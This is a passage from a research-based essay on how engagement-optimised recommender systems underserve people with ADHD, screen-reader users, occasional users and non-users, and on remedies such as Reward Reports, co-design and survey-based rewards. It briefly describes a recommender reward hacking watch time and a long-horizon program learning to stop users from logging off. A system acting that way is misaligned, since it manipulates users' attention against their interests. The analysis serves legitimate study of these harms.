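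These recommenders had apparently identified the interests of people with ADHD about as well as anyone else's, so better prediction of interest would do little about the regret. Lex calls the result an engagement trap. In the university's press release, idw's *Short-Video Algorithms as a Digital Trap for People with ADHD* (2026), she says this means that recommendations seem highly relevant but people find it very hard to stop.

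The two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues offers one possible explanation, though Lex's study didn't test it. Suppose two people get equal value from a feed while they want to be there (v̄ = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5). Once they no longer want to be there, one stays for each new item with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.75. The first sees an average of three items and gains a utility of 3, while the second sees an average of five and gains 1. If session length is the measure of success, the feed appears to work better for the second person, even though that person benefits less.

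Lex's participants described their own experience, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the recommender from the effect of ADHD. A person who often loses track of time may also do so while cooking or playing a game. To isolate the recommender's effect, researchers would have to give the same people a different feed, or one with a natural stopping point, and see whether the gap between the groups narrows.

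People without ADHD also experience time blindness. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of social media sessions that people regretted, found that it was one of the most common experiences among participants. Some knew they had gone past their intended time and still couldn't stop, while others noticed only afterwards how long they had spent. A clock on the screen might help people who don't notice the time, but it offers little to those who know they have gone over and can't stop.

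*A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD* (2025) tested 135 social network users on dark patterns, which are deceptive design tricks. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how well they recognised the tricks, and participants with ADHD avoided some of them more often. Any difficulty people with ADHD have with stopping may therefore be specific to endless, well-chosen recommendations, and companies shouldn't assume that it extends to every decision a person makes in an app.

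For *Evaluating ADHD Users' Experience with Commercial Recommender Systems*, Khan, Knijnenburg and Dixon (2024) interviewed six adults with ADHD while they used services such as YouTube, Amazon and Netflix, and built a preliminary four-step theory from their accounts. First, an appealing recommendation draws the person away from what they meant to do. They then hyperfocus, concentrating so intensely that they don't notice anything else. Next, they lose their sense of time and forget their original task. When they realise this, they blame themselves. One participant, a lawyer, sometimes kept watching until 3:30 in the morning although he had to get up for work at 7:30, and those hours count towards watch time like any others.

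Four of the six had uninstalled apps to protect themselves. In the data, such a person appears as a heavy user who suddenly stops using the app. Everything they watched before leaving can still train the model as positive examples, but their reason for leaving is not recorded. A short A/B test might record only their long sessions and end before they uninstall.

Khan and colleagues recruited their six participants through one another and had no comparison group, so their theory is a starting point for larger studies. Some participants also described benefits, such as finding other people with ADHD through TikTok's recommendations, and one said the videos "made me feel a little bit less alone", but overall the six thought the harm was greater. The 32 adults with ADHD interviewed for *I've Become More Myself* had a more mixed relationship with short videos, which the paper connects with their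 self-understanding, well-being and relationships. A platform that showed people with ADHD fewer recommendations would reduce their regret but might also cut them off from people they were glad to find.

### Detecting assistive technology

A recommender could interpret dwell time better if it could detect a screen reader. Browsers don't report this to websites, but a person's behaviour may reveal it. In *Supporting the selection of web content modality based on user interactions logs*, de Moraes, de Santana and Braga (2016) recorded 261 visits to the home page of a Brazilian university's accessibility service. In 31 of them, the visitors said they used assistive technology, such as a screen reader. For each visit, they counted 23 kinds of event, including clicks, key presses, mouse movements and changes of keyboard focus. They tried 70 algorithms for distinguishing the assistive technology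 visits from the rest, and the best had precision and recall above 94%, so there were few false alarms and few misses.

The method works because assistive technology changes the mix of events. A person who navigates a page by keyboard produces many key presses and focus changes but little mouse movement. However, the method would probably be less accurate in ordinary use than the reported figures suggest. De Moraes and colleagues rebalanced the data before testing so that the 31 visits carried as much weight as the other 230. If they did this by repeating visits, the training data may have included copies of the test cases.

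Rebalancing also hides how many false alarms the method would produce where assistive technology is rare. Suppose that 2% of a website's visitors use it, and that the algorithm identifies 94% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 visitors, it would flag 188 people who use assistive technology and 490 who don't. If the website changed its layout for everyone flagged, 72% of those changes would be for people who don't use assistive technology. A platform could make much better guesses from a year of someone's sessions than from one visit to one page.

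De Moraes and colleagues wanted websites to offer text, audio or video automatically, so that disabled people wouldn't have to find and adjust settings. Samuel Proulx, who works for the accessibility company Fable, argues against detecting disability at all. In *Disability and privacy*, he warns that an insurer could use the information to deny coverage, and that advertisers could stop showing disabled people products because of mistaken ideas about their interests. Many disabled people also value going online without their disability being the first thing others learn about them. In his experience, separate versions for disabled users cost more and fall behind when the main version changes.

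His most relevant example for recommenders is a social network that hides pictures from blind users, who then can't ask for descriptions because they don't know the pictures exist. A feed that ranks by engagement could do this without detecting that anyone is blind. If a blind person never likes pictures that lack descriptions, the model will predict that they won't like the next one and rank it lower. Refusing to identify disabled users protects them from some kinds of discrimination, but a recommender can still treat them differently.

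Adapting to a disability may require a company to detect it, and a record of who is disabled is itself a danger. But a company can label its buttons, describe its pictures and offer an alternative to the long press for everyone, without knowing who needs these features. It can also correct for generally slow reading or listening by comparing each person's dwell time with their own average, as the Chinese video platform did with viewing time. This wouldn't help with the listener in the table, who spends the same time on posts they enjoy and posts they reject, so the recommender would have to rely on likes or other signals.

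A company could also let people say that they use a screen reader and want the recommender to account for it. Proulx thinks good design should make even that question unnecessary. He is probably right about layouts, but good design gives a ranking model no information about why a person spent 12 seconds on a post. Asking people whether they use a screen reader is less intrusive than inferring it, provided that they can decline without losing anything and the company uses the answer for nothing else.

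### Missing tests of live recommenders

No one appears to have directly tested how production rankers treat disabled people's behaviour. Khan and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers weren't training or testing recommenders specifically with neurodivergent users, and warned that this could make recommendations significantly less accurate for them. Lex's finding of similar perceived relevance for people with ADHD on short-video platforms is some evidence against this, though perceived relevance is a broad measure. Hersh and Leporini call the whole area minimally researched for blind people.

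The screen-reader error would be fairly easy to test. Testers could go through the same posts on two accounts, one with a screen reader and one without, reject the same posts on each, and compare the app's recorded dwell times. Outsiders could do part of this if the platform let them download those times. To learn whether the error affects rankings, they would also need to see how the two accounts' feeds changed afterwards.

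Unequal harm is harder to detect because an average can hide it, even when every person counts equally. Zhu and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.8% of adults have ADHD. Suppose a redesign raises satisfaction by 1 point for everyone else and lowers it by 10 points for them. The average change is:

0.932 × 1 − 0.068 × 10 = +0.25 points

The company would launch the redesign. To notice the loss, it would need to analyze each group separately, which it could do with volunteers who disclose a diagnosis for that purpose. It would have to ask them about regret as well as relevance, because Lex's two groups looked alike on relevance.

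## How users and values come to be treated as out of scope

The company in that example launches because the average rises, which was its condition for launching, and it never has to decide that people with ADHD don't matter. People and values are out of scope when those who design, train and evaluate a system don't expect it to handle them. Companies and researchers set some of these limits on purpose and write them down. Other limits follow from decisions about something else, such as choosing to log events that are easy to log, and the people who made those decisions may not know they have excluded anyone.

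### The choices behind one video feed

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary video app. A video plays when someone opens the app, and the next one starts when the video ends or the person swipes. A reinforcement learning program picks each video based on what the person has watched and skipped, and its reward is total watch time. Before the program learns anything, its designers have decided what information it receives, what counts as success and how far ahead it plans. The paper calls these choices pruning information, defining rewards and scoping the horizon.

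Designers also have to decide who the user is. In practice, they usually treat each account as one user, because apps store viewing histories by account. If a grandmother and two children share a tablet, the app treats them as a single viewer, even though no engineer decided to exclude the children. Sometimes the account holder chooses on behalf of other people. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that recommends children's books to teachers. The system can learn from the teachers' choices, but the children who read the books may never use it.

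Pruning information means limiting what the program can observe. This app records only which videos a person saw and how much of each one played. Designers have good reasons to record so little, because a program with fewer inputs learns faster and needs less computing power, and collecting less data protects privacy. But in the log, a viewer who left because the baby woke up looks the same as one who was bored.

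Gilbert and colleagues warn that other people may start to organise their work around whatever a dominant system can sense. They call this regulatory capture, and their main example is traffic. If a city's self-driving cars sensed only the distance to other vehicles, the city might rebuild its crossings to suit the cars, at the expense of pedestrians who rely on eye contact and gestures. With the video app, newsrooms might similarly judge their own reports by watch time because the platform gives them that figure. Gilbert and colleagues note that journalists already face pressure to change stories to suit metrics.

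Defining the reward as watch time leaves out whatever watch time doesn't measure. The program may then increase watch time in ways nobody wanted, which engineers call reward hacking. Designers can look for this with an ablation study, in which they remove one part of the reward and see how the program's behaviour changes. An ablation can show that one term has too much influence, but it can't reveal the effect of something that was never in the reward. Gilbert and colleagues therefore want designers to track measures of the program's behaviour that are kept out of the reward.

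The time horizon over which engagement is measured determines which consequences count. Suppose one version of a feed keeps a user on the app for 40 minutes a night until she deletes it after ten nights, and another keeps her on it for 25 minutes a night indefinitely. In a two-week test, the first version wins by 400 minutes to 350. The second catches up after 16 nights and leads by 750 to 400 after 30. A company that chose two weeks because its tests always run that long has excluded her reason for leaving without discussing it.

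A longer horizon isn't always better for the user. Gilbert and colleagues point out that a program planning further ahead could learn to recognise when someone is about to log off and show them something to prevent it. It would then be harder to tell a feed that people value from one they can't stop using. They conclude that the right horizon depends on the activity, and that designers should record why they chose it.

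When the new version reaches an A/B test, the company can check results separately only for the groups it can identify. Problems that show up anyway are often labeled "edge cases" or "known limitations", but an edge case can still affect many people. On a service with a billion users, a fault that affects one in a thousand affects a million. Other problems go to another team. If some people can't perform the swipe that skips a video, the ranking team may reasonably pass the complaint to the accessibility team. While the accessibility team plans a new button, the ranking team keeps training its model on logs in which those people never skip anything, and no one is responsible for how the missing skips affect the ranking.

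Research fields can divide problems in a similar way. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) compare three areas of AI research and argue that each is organised around one danger: extinction for AI safety, inequality for fair machine learning, and accidents for work on robots and other machines that interact with people. Because of how researchers in each area define their problem, they put off dealing with some social risks. The evidence concerns academic fields, so it only suggests how departments in a company might behave.

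### People removed from research datasets

Researchers outside the platforms mostly test recommenders on public datasets, which often leave out people with little recorded activity. The best-known example is MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from a website of the same name. GroupLens, the University of Minnesota research group behind it, explains in the notes to an early version that it removed everyone with fewer than 20 ratings or with incomplete demographic information. A later version with 20 million ratings kept the 20-rating minimum and included no demographic information (GroupLens, 2016), so researchers who use it can't check whether an algorithm works equally well for women and men, or for people of different ages.

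Beel and Brunel (2019), in *Data Pruning in Recommender Systems Research*, measured what the 20-rating minimum removes. Using a sample from the one version of MovieLens without a minimum, they found that it excludes 42% of users but only 5% of ratings. They then ran six algorithms and compared the root-mean-square error, which for n ratings is:

RMSE = √(Σ(predicted rating − actual rating)² / n)

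The average error was 0.84 for people with at least 20 ratings and 1.03 for those the minimum excludes. Over all ratings it was 0.86, because the excluded people supply so few of them, so an average over the full dataset still hides most of the difference. If each person counted equally and had their group's average error, the figure would be √(0.58 × 0.84² + 0.42 × 1.03²), or about 0.92.

Joseph Konstan, one of the founders of MovieLens, gave Beel and Brunel two reasons for the minimum number of ratings per person. First, researchers need enough ratings from each person to train an algorithm on some and test it on the rest. Second, newcomers mostly rated films that the website had picked for them, so their first ratings showed less about their own choices. A later study, cited in Winter's bachelor's thesis, *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (2025), supports the second reason. It found that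 the first 15 or so ratings on MovieLens revealed little about people's preferences.

Beel and Brunel's six algorithms also ranked in the same order with and without the excluded people, so the minimum may be harmless for a researcher who only wants to choose among similar algorithms. Beel and Brunel expected the order to change more often if the algorithms were more varied or the minimum excluded more people. A review that Winter cites found that requiring ten interactions per person instead of five significantly changed the rankings on some datasets.

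Other datasets lose far more people. Winter applied several minimums to datasets of Amazon reviews, Yelp business reviews and check-ins on Gowalla.

| Dataset | Users left, minimum 5 | Users left, minimum 10 | Users left, minimum 20 | Interactions left, minimum 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, CDs and vinyl | 28% | 15% | 7% | 60% |
| Amazon, toys and games | 25% | 14% | 7% | 61% |
| Gowalla | 75% | 59% | 35% | 83% |
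| Yelp | 14% | 5% | 2% | 27% |

These shares would be higher on the complete datasets. Winter first reduced each dataset to a random 3 million interactions and, except for Gowalla, kept only ratings of four or more, which lowered each person's count. Even so, a minimum of ten interactions per person, which is common in the field, can remove most of the people and still leave a large dataset.

Excluding users with little recorded activity can also make algorithms look better than they are. In Winter's tests, the older types of algorithm scored higher when she both trained and tested them on the reduced data, but most of that gain vanished when she tested them on data from all users. On the data from all users, every algorithm did worse as she raised the minimum activity required for inclusion in training, partly because there was less data to learn from.

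GroupLens deliberately excluded occasional users from its data and disclosed that it had done so. The exclusion becomes harder to see when another team uses the data and writes about "users" in general. In one review that Winter cites, 44% of studies reported nothing about data preparation. Occasional users can be overlooked without anyone deciding that they don't matter. One group sets a sensible minimum activity level for its own purposes, a second adopts the dataset because it is standard, and a third reads that an algorithm works well for users.

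### The default user in recommender research

Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) argue in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that the problem goes beyond the choice of dataset. They write that researchers still treat behaviour as the truth about what people want, and usually test an algorithm on whether it can predict items that people found without it. If someone wanted a film about beekeeping but never came across one, no such film appears in her history, so an algorithm that would have recommended it gets no credit. The test therefore favours algorithms that reproduce what the old system did, and leaves out the needs that system failed to meet.

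Their paper is a polemic, and some of its evidence is personal, such as their experience of reviewers who rejected studies of people for not improving an algorithm. But they also cite a review of research on evaluation, in which 32% of papers used a single metric and nearly half used a single dataset. Better methods exist, including shared platforms for testing recommenders with real readers, but Said and colleagues say the field has not yet adopted them consistently.

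Burke and colleagues say that researchers evaluate recommenders almost exclusively from the point of view of the person who receives the recommendations, and neglect everyone else. This is compatible with the criticism that researchers neglect users, because the "user" at the centre of this research is mostly a record of past interactions. Researchers can devote nearly all their attention to that record and still learn little about the person who produced it or about anyone else the recommendations affect.

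### The framing trap

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) give a general account of how technical work leaves out what matters. They define the framing trap as failing to model the whole system over which a social criterion, such as fairness, is supposed to hold. Computer scientists simplify a problem by drawing a boundary around part of it, and Selbst and colleagues observe that they often do this implicitly, through "accidents of opportunity and access to data".

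Their main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Its makers may guarantee that it treats two racial groups alike. But judges decide whom to release, and they don't always follow the software's recommendations. Suppose it recommends release for 70% of each group. If a judge accepts every such recommendation for one group and half of them for the other, and releases nobody else, the release rates are 70% and 35%. The recommendations still satisfy the guarantee even though the outcome is unfair, because the boundary used for the guarantee left out the judge.

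Selbst and colleagues distinguish three frames, each wider than the last, that also fit the video app. In the algorithmic frame, engineers ask only whether the model predicts watch time accurately. In the data frame, they also ask whether the log is a fair record, and most corrections for position, video length and heavy users belong there. The sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions around the model, including the family sharing the tablet, the video makers who change their work to suit the ranking, and the managers who decide what to launch. Engineers could give every viewer equal weight in training, but this might not help if managers then launched whichever version had the highest total watch time.

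Selbst and colleagues accept that a model that included every person and institution involved would lose the benefits of simplifying. They advise including at least one social element along with the technical ones, and stating which parts an evaluation covers so that others know how far its guarantee extends. This advice is workable, but a company must still choose which social element to include. A video platform could include the satisfaction of its video makers, which matters to it commercially, and still ignore the children on the shared tablet.

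### Vagueness and hard choices

Some limits are hard to set because the concept behind them is vague. Philosophers' standard example is a heap of sand. If someone removes one grain at a time, it is unclear which grain's removal stops it from being a heap. The designers of a video app face the same problem if they want to prevent excessive viewing, because there is no particular minute at which an evening's viewing becomes excessive.

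*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) links three philosophical views of vagueness to ways people try to make AI systems safe. Epistemicists hold that a vague concept has a sharp boundary but we don't know where it is, so a designer who agrees will collect more behavioural data to learn what people prefer. Ontic incomparabilists hold that the world doesn't settle where the boundary lies, so no model could capture everything people value. The paper associates this view with the right to refuse a system altogether. Semantic indeterminists hold that a concept is as definite as a community's agreement about how to use it, and the paper associates this view with efforts to agree on definitions of fairness and then equalise outcomes.

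They consider each response incomplete, because some decisions are what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices. In a hard choice, the options matter to a similar degree, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. For example, one setting of the feed might give a lonely person hours of company, while another might help someone else get to bed on time. More data could show how many people each setting helps, but not how much company is worth an hour's sleep. The app still needs a setting, so if nobody discusses the question, an engineer answers it by choosing a number.

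Dobbe and colleagues want developers to notice such moments and bring in the people affected, including those who object. Once a system is running, people should be able to leave without penalty (exit) and to raise concerns and have them considered (voice). Voice matters more on large social platforms because leaving has become difficult. If objections to a design persist, not building it should remain an option.

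The framework is conceptual, and Dobbe and colleagues don't test whether it leads to better systems. It could also make ordinary negligence seem like a deep problem. Whether a button works with a screen reader is a factual question, and the epistemicist is right to advise finding out. The idea of a hard choice is useful for the questions that remain after a company has established the facts, and companies that haven't checked who is missing from their data still have many facts to establish.

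### Values that no click expresses

A person may want to live in a society where people can argue about politics and still learn from each other, but they can't express that wish by pressing a button in a feed. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, use democratic deliberation as their example of a value that people rarely express through a single choice a recommender could observe. They add that ranking by individual engagement tends to reproduce collective-action failures, where each person does what suits them and everyone ends up worse off.

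Suppose 1,000 people use a feed, and watching a provocative clip gives a viewer a benefit of 1. Each viewing also worsens public debate slightly, which harms each of the 1,000 people by 0.002. Someone who skips the clip gives up 1 and spares herself only 0.002, so everyone watches. Each person then gains 1 and loses 1,000 × 0.002 = 2. Everyone would be better off if nobody watched, but the log records only the 1,000 viewings and not the harm.

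Asking people about individual posts wouldn't necessarily help, because each person could truthfully say that she wanted to see the clip. To learn what she thinks about the debate as a whole, someone would have to ask what she wants the feed to show everybody. This gap differs from the one between impulse and considered preference, because a person with perfect self-control would still watch the clip if she were thinking only of her own evening.

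The example assumes that the clips harm public debate, but Lazar and colleagues describe the evidence on recommenders' effects as mixed. People also disagree about what good debate looks like. A company that promoted its own idea of it would be using the concentrated power over attention that Lazar and colleagues object to. That is a reason to be careful about who defines the value, but it doesn't make engagement neutral, because a feed that ignores the state of public debate can still affect it.

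### People affected without using the system

Some of the people a feed affects never open it. Burke and colleagues use the term downstream stakeholders for people affected by what users do with recommendations, such as pupils who receive the books their teacher picked. Third-party stakeholders have no direct contact with the system but have an interest in it or are affected by it. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) adds the subjects of an item, such as a community covered in a news story.

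If someone films a stranger falling over in the street and posts the clip, and two million people watch it to the end, the feed counts two million successes. The stranger has no account, so she has no dwell time, no "not interested" button and no place in the A/B test. Giving every user equal weight or surveying viewers wouldn't help her. She can't leave a service she never joined, so she can only complain, and she may not know where.

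Standard datasets contain almost nothing about anyone except the people who receive recommendations, so research offers little help here. Burke and colleagues say that evaluators will usually have to gather this information themselves. To measure harm to the stranger in the clip, a company could start by counting the complaints and removal requests it already receives from people without accounts, and report them beside watch time when it tests a new ranker. This would miss everyone who didn't complain, but it would measure part of a harm that currently counts as zero.

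### When a boundary is unjustified

Every recommender has to leave something out, so an omission alone doesn't show that anyone did wrong. A film service can't model each viewer's friendships, and most people would object if it tried. Critics need a way to tell a reasonable omission from a bad one. Work by Selbst, Dobbe, Gilbert and their colleagues suggests asking who is worse off because of the omission, whether those people can contest it, and whether anyone has recorded it. The expense and risks of including what was left out also matter.

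The MovieLens minimum meets these standards fairly well. GroupLens recorded it and gave reasons, and anyone who disagrees can use the version without a minimum. It does little direct harm, because excluding someone from a research dataset doesn't change what that person sees. The harm comes later, if a service chooses an algorithm based on such tests and it works badly for occasional users. Most of the responsibility then lies with those who applied the result to people it didn't cover.

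A company's decision not to infer which users are disabled is harder to judge, because it protects disabled people from discrimination but may also give them worse recommendations. Even a justified limit can leave some people worse served, which gives the company more reason to help them in other ways.

The swipe that some people can't perform fails on every count. The people it excludes are harmed by it and may be unable to use the complaint form either, and nobody recorded the limit because it wasn't a deliberate choice. An alternative button would be easy to add. The stranger in the video is in a similar position, except that protecting her might mean removing clips that other people have a legitimate interest in seeing.

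These standards can conflict. A company might document a harmful limit perfectly without making it fair, and the people affected might be too few or too scattered to contest it. Who is harmed should therefore usually matter most. A limit is hardest to defend when the company gains and people who never agreed to it lose, and easiest when those who set it also suffer from its failures, as when a company loses subscribers because it used a short test horizon.

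### Reward Reports

To make such choices visible, Gilbert and colleagues propose that designers write a Reward Report for each system. The report records what the system optimises, which kinds of feedback it uses, which alternatives the designers considered, why they thought the specification appropriate and when they will revise it. For the video app, a report might state that the reward is watch time within one session, that the designers rejected a weekly survey because too few people answered, and that the app can't tell who is watching on a shared account. It might also commit the designers to reconsidering the reward if more heavy viewers start deleting the app.

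Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* that a Reward Report is meant to change as people react to the system and engineers retrain it, whereas a model card, the standard summary of a trained model, describes the model at one moment. The paper includes reports on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, a game-playing program, a traffic-control project and MovieLens. A public repository contains more reports and accepts contributions.

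These examples show that the format can describe very different systems, including a recommender, but not that writing a report changes a reward or helps the people the reward leaves out. To test that, researchers would need to compare the decisions product teams make with and without a report.

A report can record only what its writers notice. Questions about feedback and rejected alternatives may prompt designers to notice an exclusion they hadn't chosen, but designers who have never met a screen-reader user could answer every question in good faith and still overlook such users. Publishing the answers could also help people game the ranking. Burke and colleagues note that platforms may withhold information from the people who supply videos or songs because some of them would use it this way. A company could deal with this by giving auditors more detail than it gives the public.

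X's published weights show outsiders how much each action counts. A report would add which other weights X tried, what it hoped to achieve, and what result would make it reconsider.

### Co-design

Co-design brings the people affected by a system into the decisions about it. It grew out of participatory design, which began in Scandinavia as a way for workers and their unions to influence the technology in their workplaces. Ekstrand and colleagues contrast co-design with normal practice in recommender systems, where designers have an idea, try it on old data and then run an A/B test. Users mainly evaluate other people's ideas, often through their behaviour alone, and have no way to object that both versions in a test measure the wrong thing.

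With co-design, people who share a tablet could help decide what the app should do when it doesn't know who is watching. People with ADHD could help define a successful session before anyone chooses a metric. Co-design addresses the main weakness of a Reward Report because the people designers overlook are well placed to point out what is missing. It could also include people who don't use the app, if someone invites them.

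There is little evidence that participatory design works for recommenders. Designers have used participatory methods for health care, emergency medical services and public administration, so the approach is feasible for complicated systems. For recommenders, Ekstrand and colleagues say that there are few examples of how to bring a wide range of values into the design process. They mention studies that asked users or artists what they wanted, including a focus group about explanations of recommendations. Such consultation is useful, but designers still decide what to build.

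Twenty people in a workshop can't represent a billion users, and those with the time and confidence to attend may resemble the active minority who already account for most of the logged activity. A company can avoid this by choosing whom to recruit, which it can't do with clicks. The participants will also disagree, and someone will have to decide whether to put the lonely viewer's needs or the tired viewer's needs first.

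The larger obstacle is that practitioners lack authority. Burke and colleagues cite research on fairness in industry which found that practitioners have little leeway to consult widely, even when they think it would be valuable. A company could also hold workshops, agree with participants on a better definition of a good session, and still launch whichever version has the higher watch time. Co-design affects the reward only if the participants' definition also counts in the launch decision.

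## Rewards built on surveys, stated values and user controls

A workshop's definition of a good session can change a feed only if someone turns it into a number the recommender can predict or a rule it has to follow. Most of the methods companies and researchers have tried add a term to the engagement formula and leave the rest in place, so they keep some of its assumptions about users and interfaces.

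### Predicted survey answers

A platform can ask a small random sample of users a question about a post, such as whether it was worth their time. It then trains a model to predict how any user would answer, just as it predicts likes, and adds the prediction to the ranking score. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys this way.

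Predictions of survey answers are weak. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, so its model accounts for about 4% of the variation (0.2² = 0.04). Such predictions may still help a platform that ranks billions of posts, and its predictions of what individuals will like aren't very accurate either.

Answers also depend on how the company phrases the question. Workshop participants had often found significant differences between asking people whether a post made them angry and asking whether it would make people angry. People rarely choose less than 4 on a five-point scale, so YouTube has used a scale with mostly favourable options, ending in "absolutely outstanding". A company can also try different wordings until the answers support a change it already wanted. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were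 "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Answers to a question chosen for that reason are poor independent evidence of what users value.

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts using predicted "worth your time" answers, which reduced views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

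Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes using survey answers to adjust video rankings. Every day, Facebook picks viewing sessions at random and asks people how well a video they just watched matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers reduce the answers to yes or no and use them to train a small model, whose inputs include the main ranker's predictions of what the person will do. Facebook then modestly boosts videos that the model predicts will match a person's interests and demotes those it predicts won't.

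According to the surveys, only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's older rules of thumb classed as matching a person's interests actually did. The new model raised that figure to 63.2%. In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. A model trained on ratings ought to improve them, so the rise in engagement is more informative. It shows that a company can sometimes please users without losing activity. Meta says every use of the model it deployed also improved retention, so these results can't show what the company would do with a model that pleased users but brought them back less often.

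Surveys remove the assumption that watching a video means valuing it. But a model that takes predicted behaviour as input still relies on the assumption that similar behaviour means similar things for different people. If most people who spend a long time on a post say that it interests them, the model may predict the same for a screen-reader user who spends a long time on every long post. The results also depend on the survey question, since one about interests would miss the extra regret that Lex found among people with ADHD.

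### Quality scores and surveys about well-being

A quality score rates an item without reference to the viewer. It may come from paid raters, a model trained on their judgments or a simple rule. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos that it considered trashy or sensationalist. After three weeks people were watching 0.5% less, but by the third month they were watching more than a group without the change. Facebook did the opposite, removing some quality terms for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Cunningham and colleagues cite both cases. In each, a two-week test would have favoured the feed that was worse even by the company's own standards.

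Some platforms also score posts by the variety of people who respond well to them, an approach known as bridging-based ranking. Facebook found in 2020 that comments that appealed to a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. Bridging-based ranking does not assume that every like is worth the same, but it still leaves out people who read without reacting.

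A company could instead ask people about their lives as a whole, but ranking changes rarely affect the answers enough to measure. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its "meaningful social interactions" change and found no difference in general well-being. Even large ranking changes typically shift such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over several weeks, so they can't guide everyday launches. This doesn't show that feeds have no effect on well-being. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users.

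### Return visits and their surrogates

Retention seems closer to what people value than a click, because coming back is a choice. But it develops slowly and rarely. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, studied 2 million infrequent visitors to a platform with billions of users. Only about 2.3% became frequent visitors within five months. In a longer analysis, users who did took 15 weeks on average.

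The Google team therefore looked for surrogates, earlier behaviours that predict the later outcome. They compared people who started with the same visiting frequency and tested measures such as the variety of topics a person watched and the share of items they finished or spent a long time on. One measure, the persistent topic ratio, is the share of a person's topics that they returned to more than a set number of times. Someone who watched videos on ten topics and returned repeatedly to four of them would have a ratio of 0.4. The measure is meant to exclude passing interests, such as looking something up for a relative.

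Some of these behaviours, including variety, predicted who would visit more often. When the team rewarded them in a reinforcement learning recommender, live experiments showed an improvement. The experiments are better evidence than the original correlation, because people who are becoming regulars may explore more topics without that exploration causing them to visit more.

Surrogates account for longer-term behavior than clicks do, but using them still assumes that more use is better for the user. Wang and colleagues define an improved experience as more frequent visits. By that definition, someone who visits a site every morning out of habit ranks above someone who learns to mend a puncture there and doesn't need it again for a year. Pinterest's reward for saves has the same limitation.

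### Inferring the reward from ambiguous feedback

Engineers normally decide in advance what a click or a skip means. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) try to learn that meaning for each person. They assume that a person is satisfied with an item, indifferent to it or dissatisfied with it, and that the recommender receives only the person's feedback.

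Their method starts by guessing which item the person saw from how they reacted. Suppose a service shows each of ten pictures with a probability of 10%. If a certain user's skips are equally common for every picture, a skip gives no clue to which one she saw, so it probably expresses indifference. If a click raises the probability that she saw picture 7 from 10% to 30%, her clicks depend strongly on the picture. The method then assigns a reward as follows:

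- 0, if the feedback doesn't more than double the probability of the item
- −1, if it does and the feedback is definitely negative
- α, a constant set by the designers, if it does and the feedback isn't definitely negative

The middle rule needs one signal with a known meaning, such as a dislike button that users never press on pictures they enjoy. The anchor method used "See less often" on Twitter for a similar purpose. The other signals can be ambiguous. In a simulation where dissatisfied users skipped items 80% of the time and pressed dislike only 20%, the recommender still learned to avoid dissatisfying them.

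Maghakian and colleagues also tested their reward on logs from a picture service with hundreds of millions of users. Compared with the service's hand-built reward, theirs was associated with 6.7% more clicks, 2.9% more likes and 7.2% more dislikes, but all three uncertainty ranges included no change. It roughly matched the hand-built reward without anyone setting weights. An earlier version without a separate category for dissatisfaction increased dislikes by 34% because it treated every strong reaction as a good one.

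This is one of the few methods that do not assume everyone signals satisfaction in the same way, which could help people whose behaviour is unusual. It does assume that each person signals in the same way for every item. A screen-reader user who hears every post to the end violates this assumption because her listening time depends on the length of the post, and the method could wrongly treat this dependence as a strong reaction. The method also assumes that people are indifferent to most items shown at random, and that feedback reveals their reaction without error, although in practice accidental taps cause errors.

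### Values set by users and by publishers

Another approach asks people what their feed should promote. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, a language model labels how strongly each post expresses the 19 values in Schwartz's theory. Users give each value a weight, positive to see more of it or negative to see less, and the labels and weights together determine the order. In simplified form:

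score = Σ (weight on a value × how strongly the post expresses it)

Two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, tested this on participants' own Twitter feeds. In the first, the weights came from a questionnaire about personal values. In the second, participants moved the controls themselves and watched the feed change. Each person then saw the re-ranked and original feeds, unlabelled, and had to say which was which. People could tell them apart but found it harder when the feed combined several values, though the difficulty levelled off as the combinations became more complicated.

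Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the average Kendall's τ between the new order and the engagement order was 0.06. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of posts that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the rankings agreed on only about 53% of pairs. The controls clearly had an effect, but the experiments tested only whether people could recognise a feed, not whether they would want to use it for a month. The method stops treating behaviour as preference, but it assumes that people want to see posts expressing the values they hold. For example, a post that warns about burglars may express security but make a reader who values security feel less safe.

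Publishers can also set the goal. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, let a newspaper choose what share of recommendations should go to each category. Their method, NAILS, multiplies the predicted probability that a reader will click an article by a correction:

new score = predicted probability × (target share of the category / current share)

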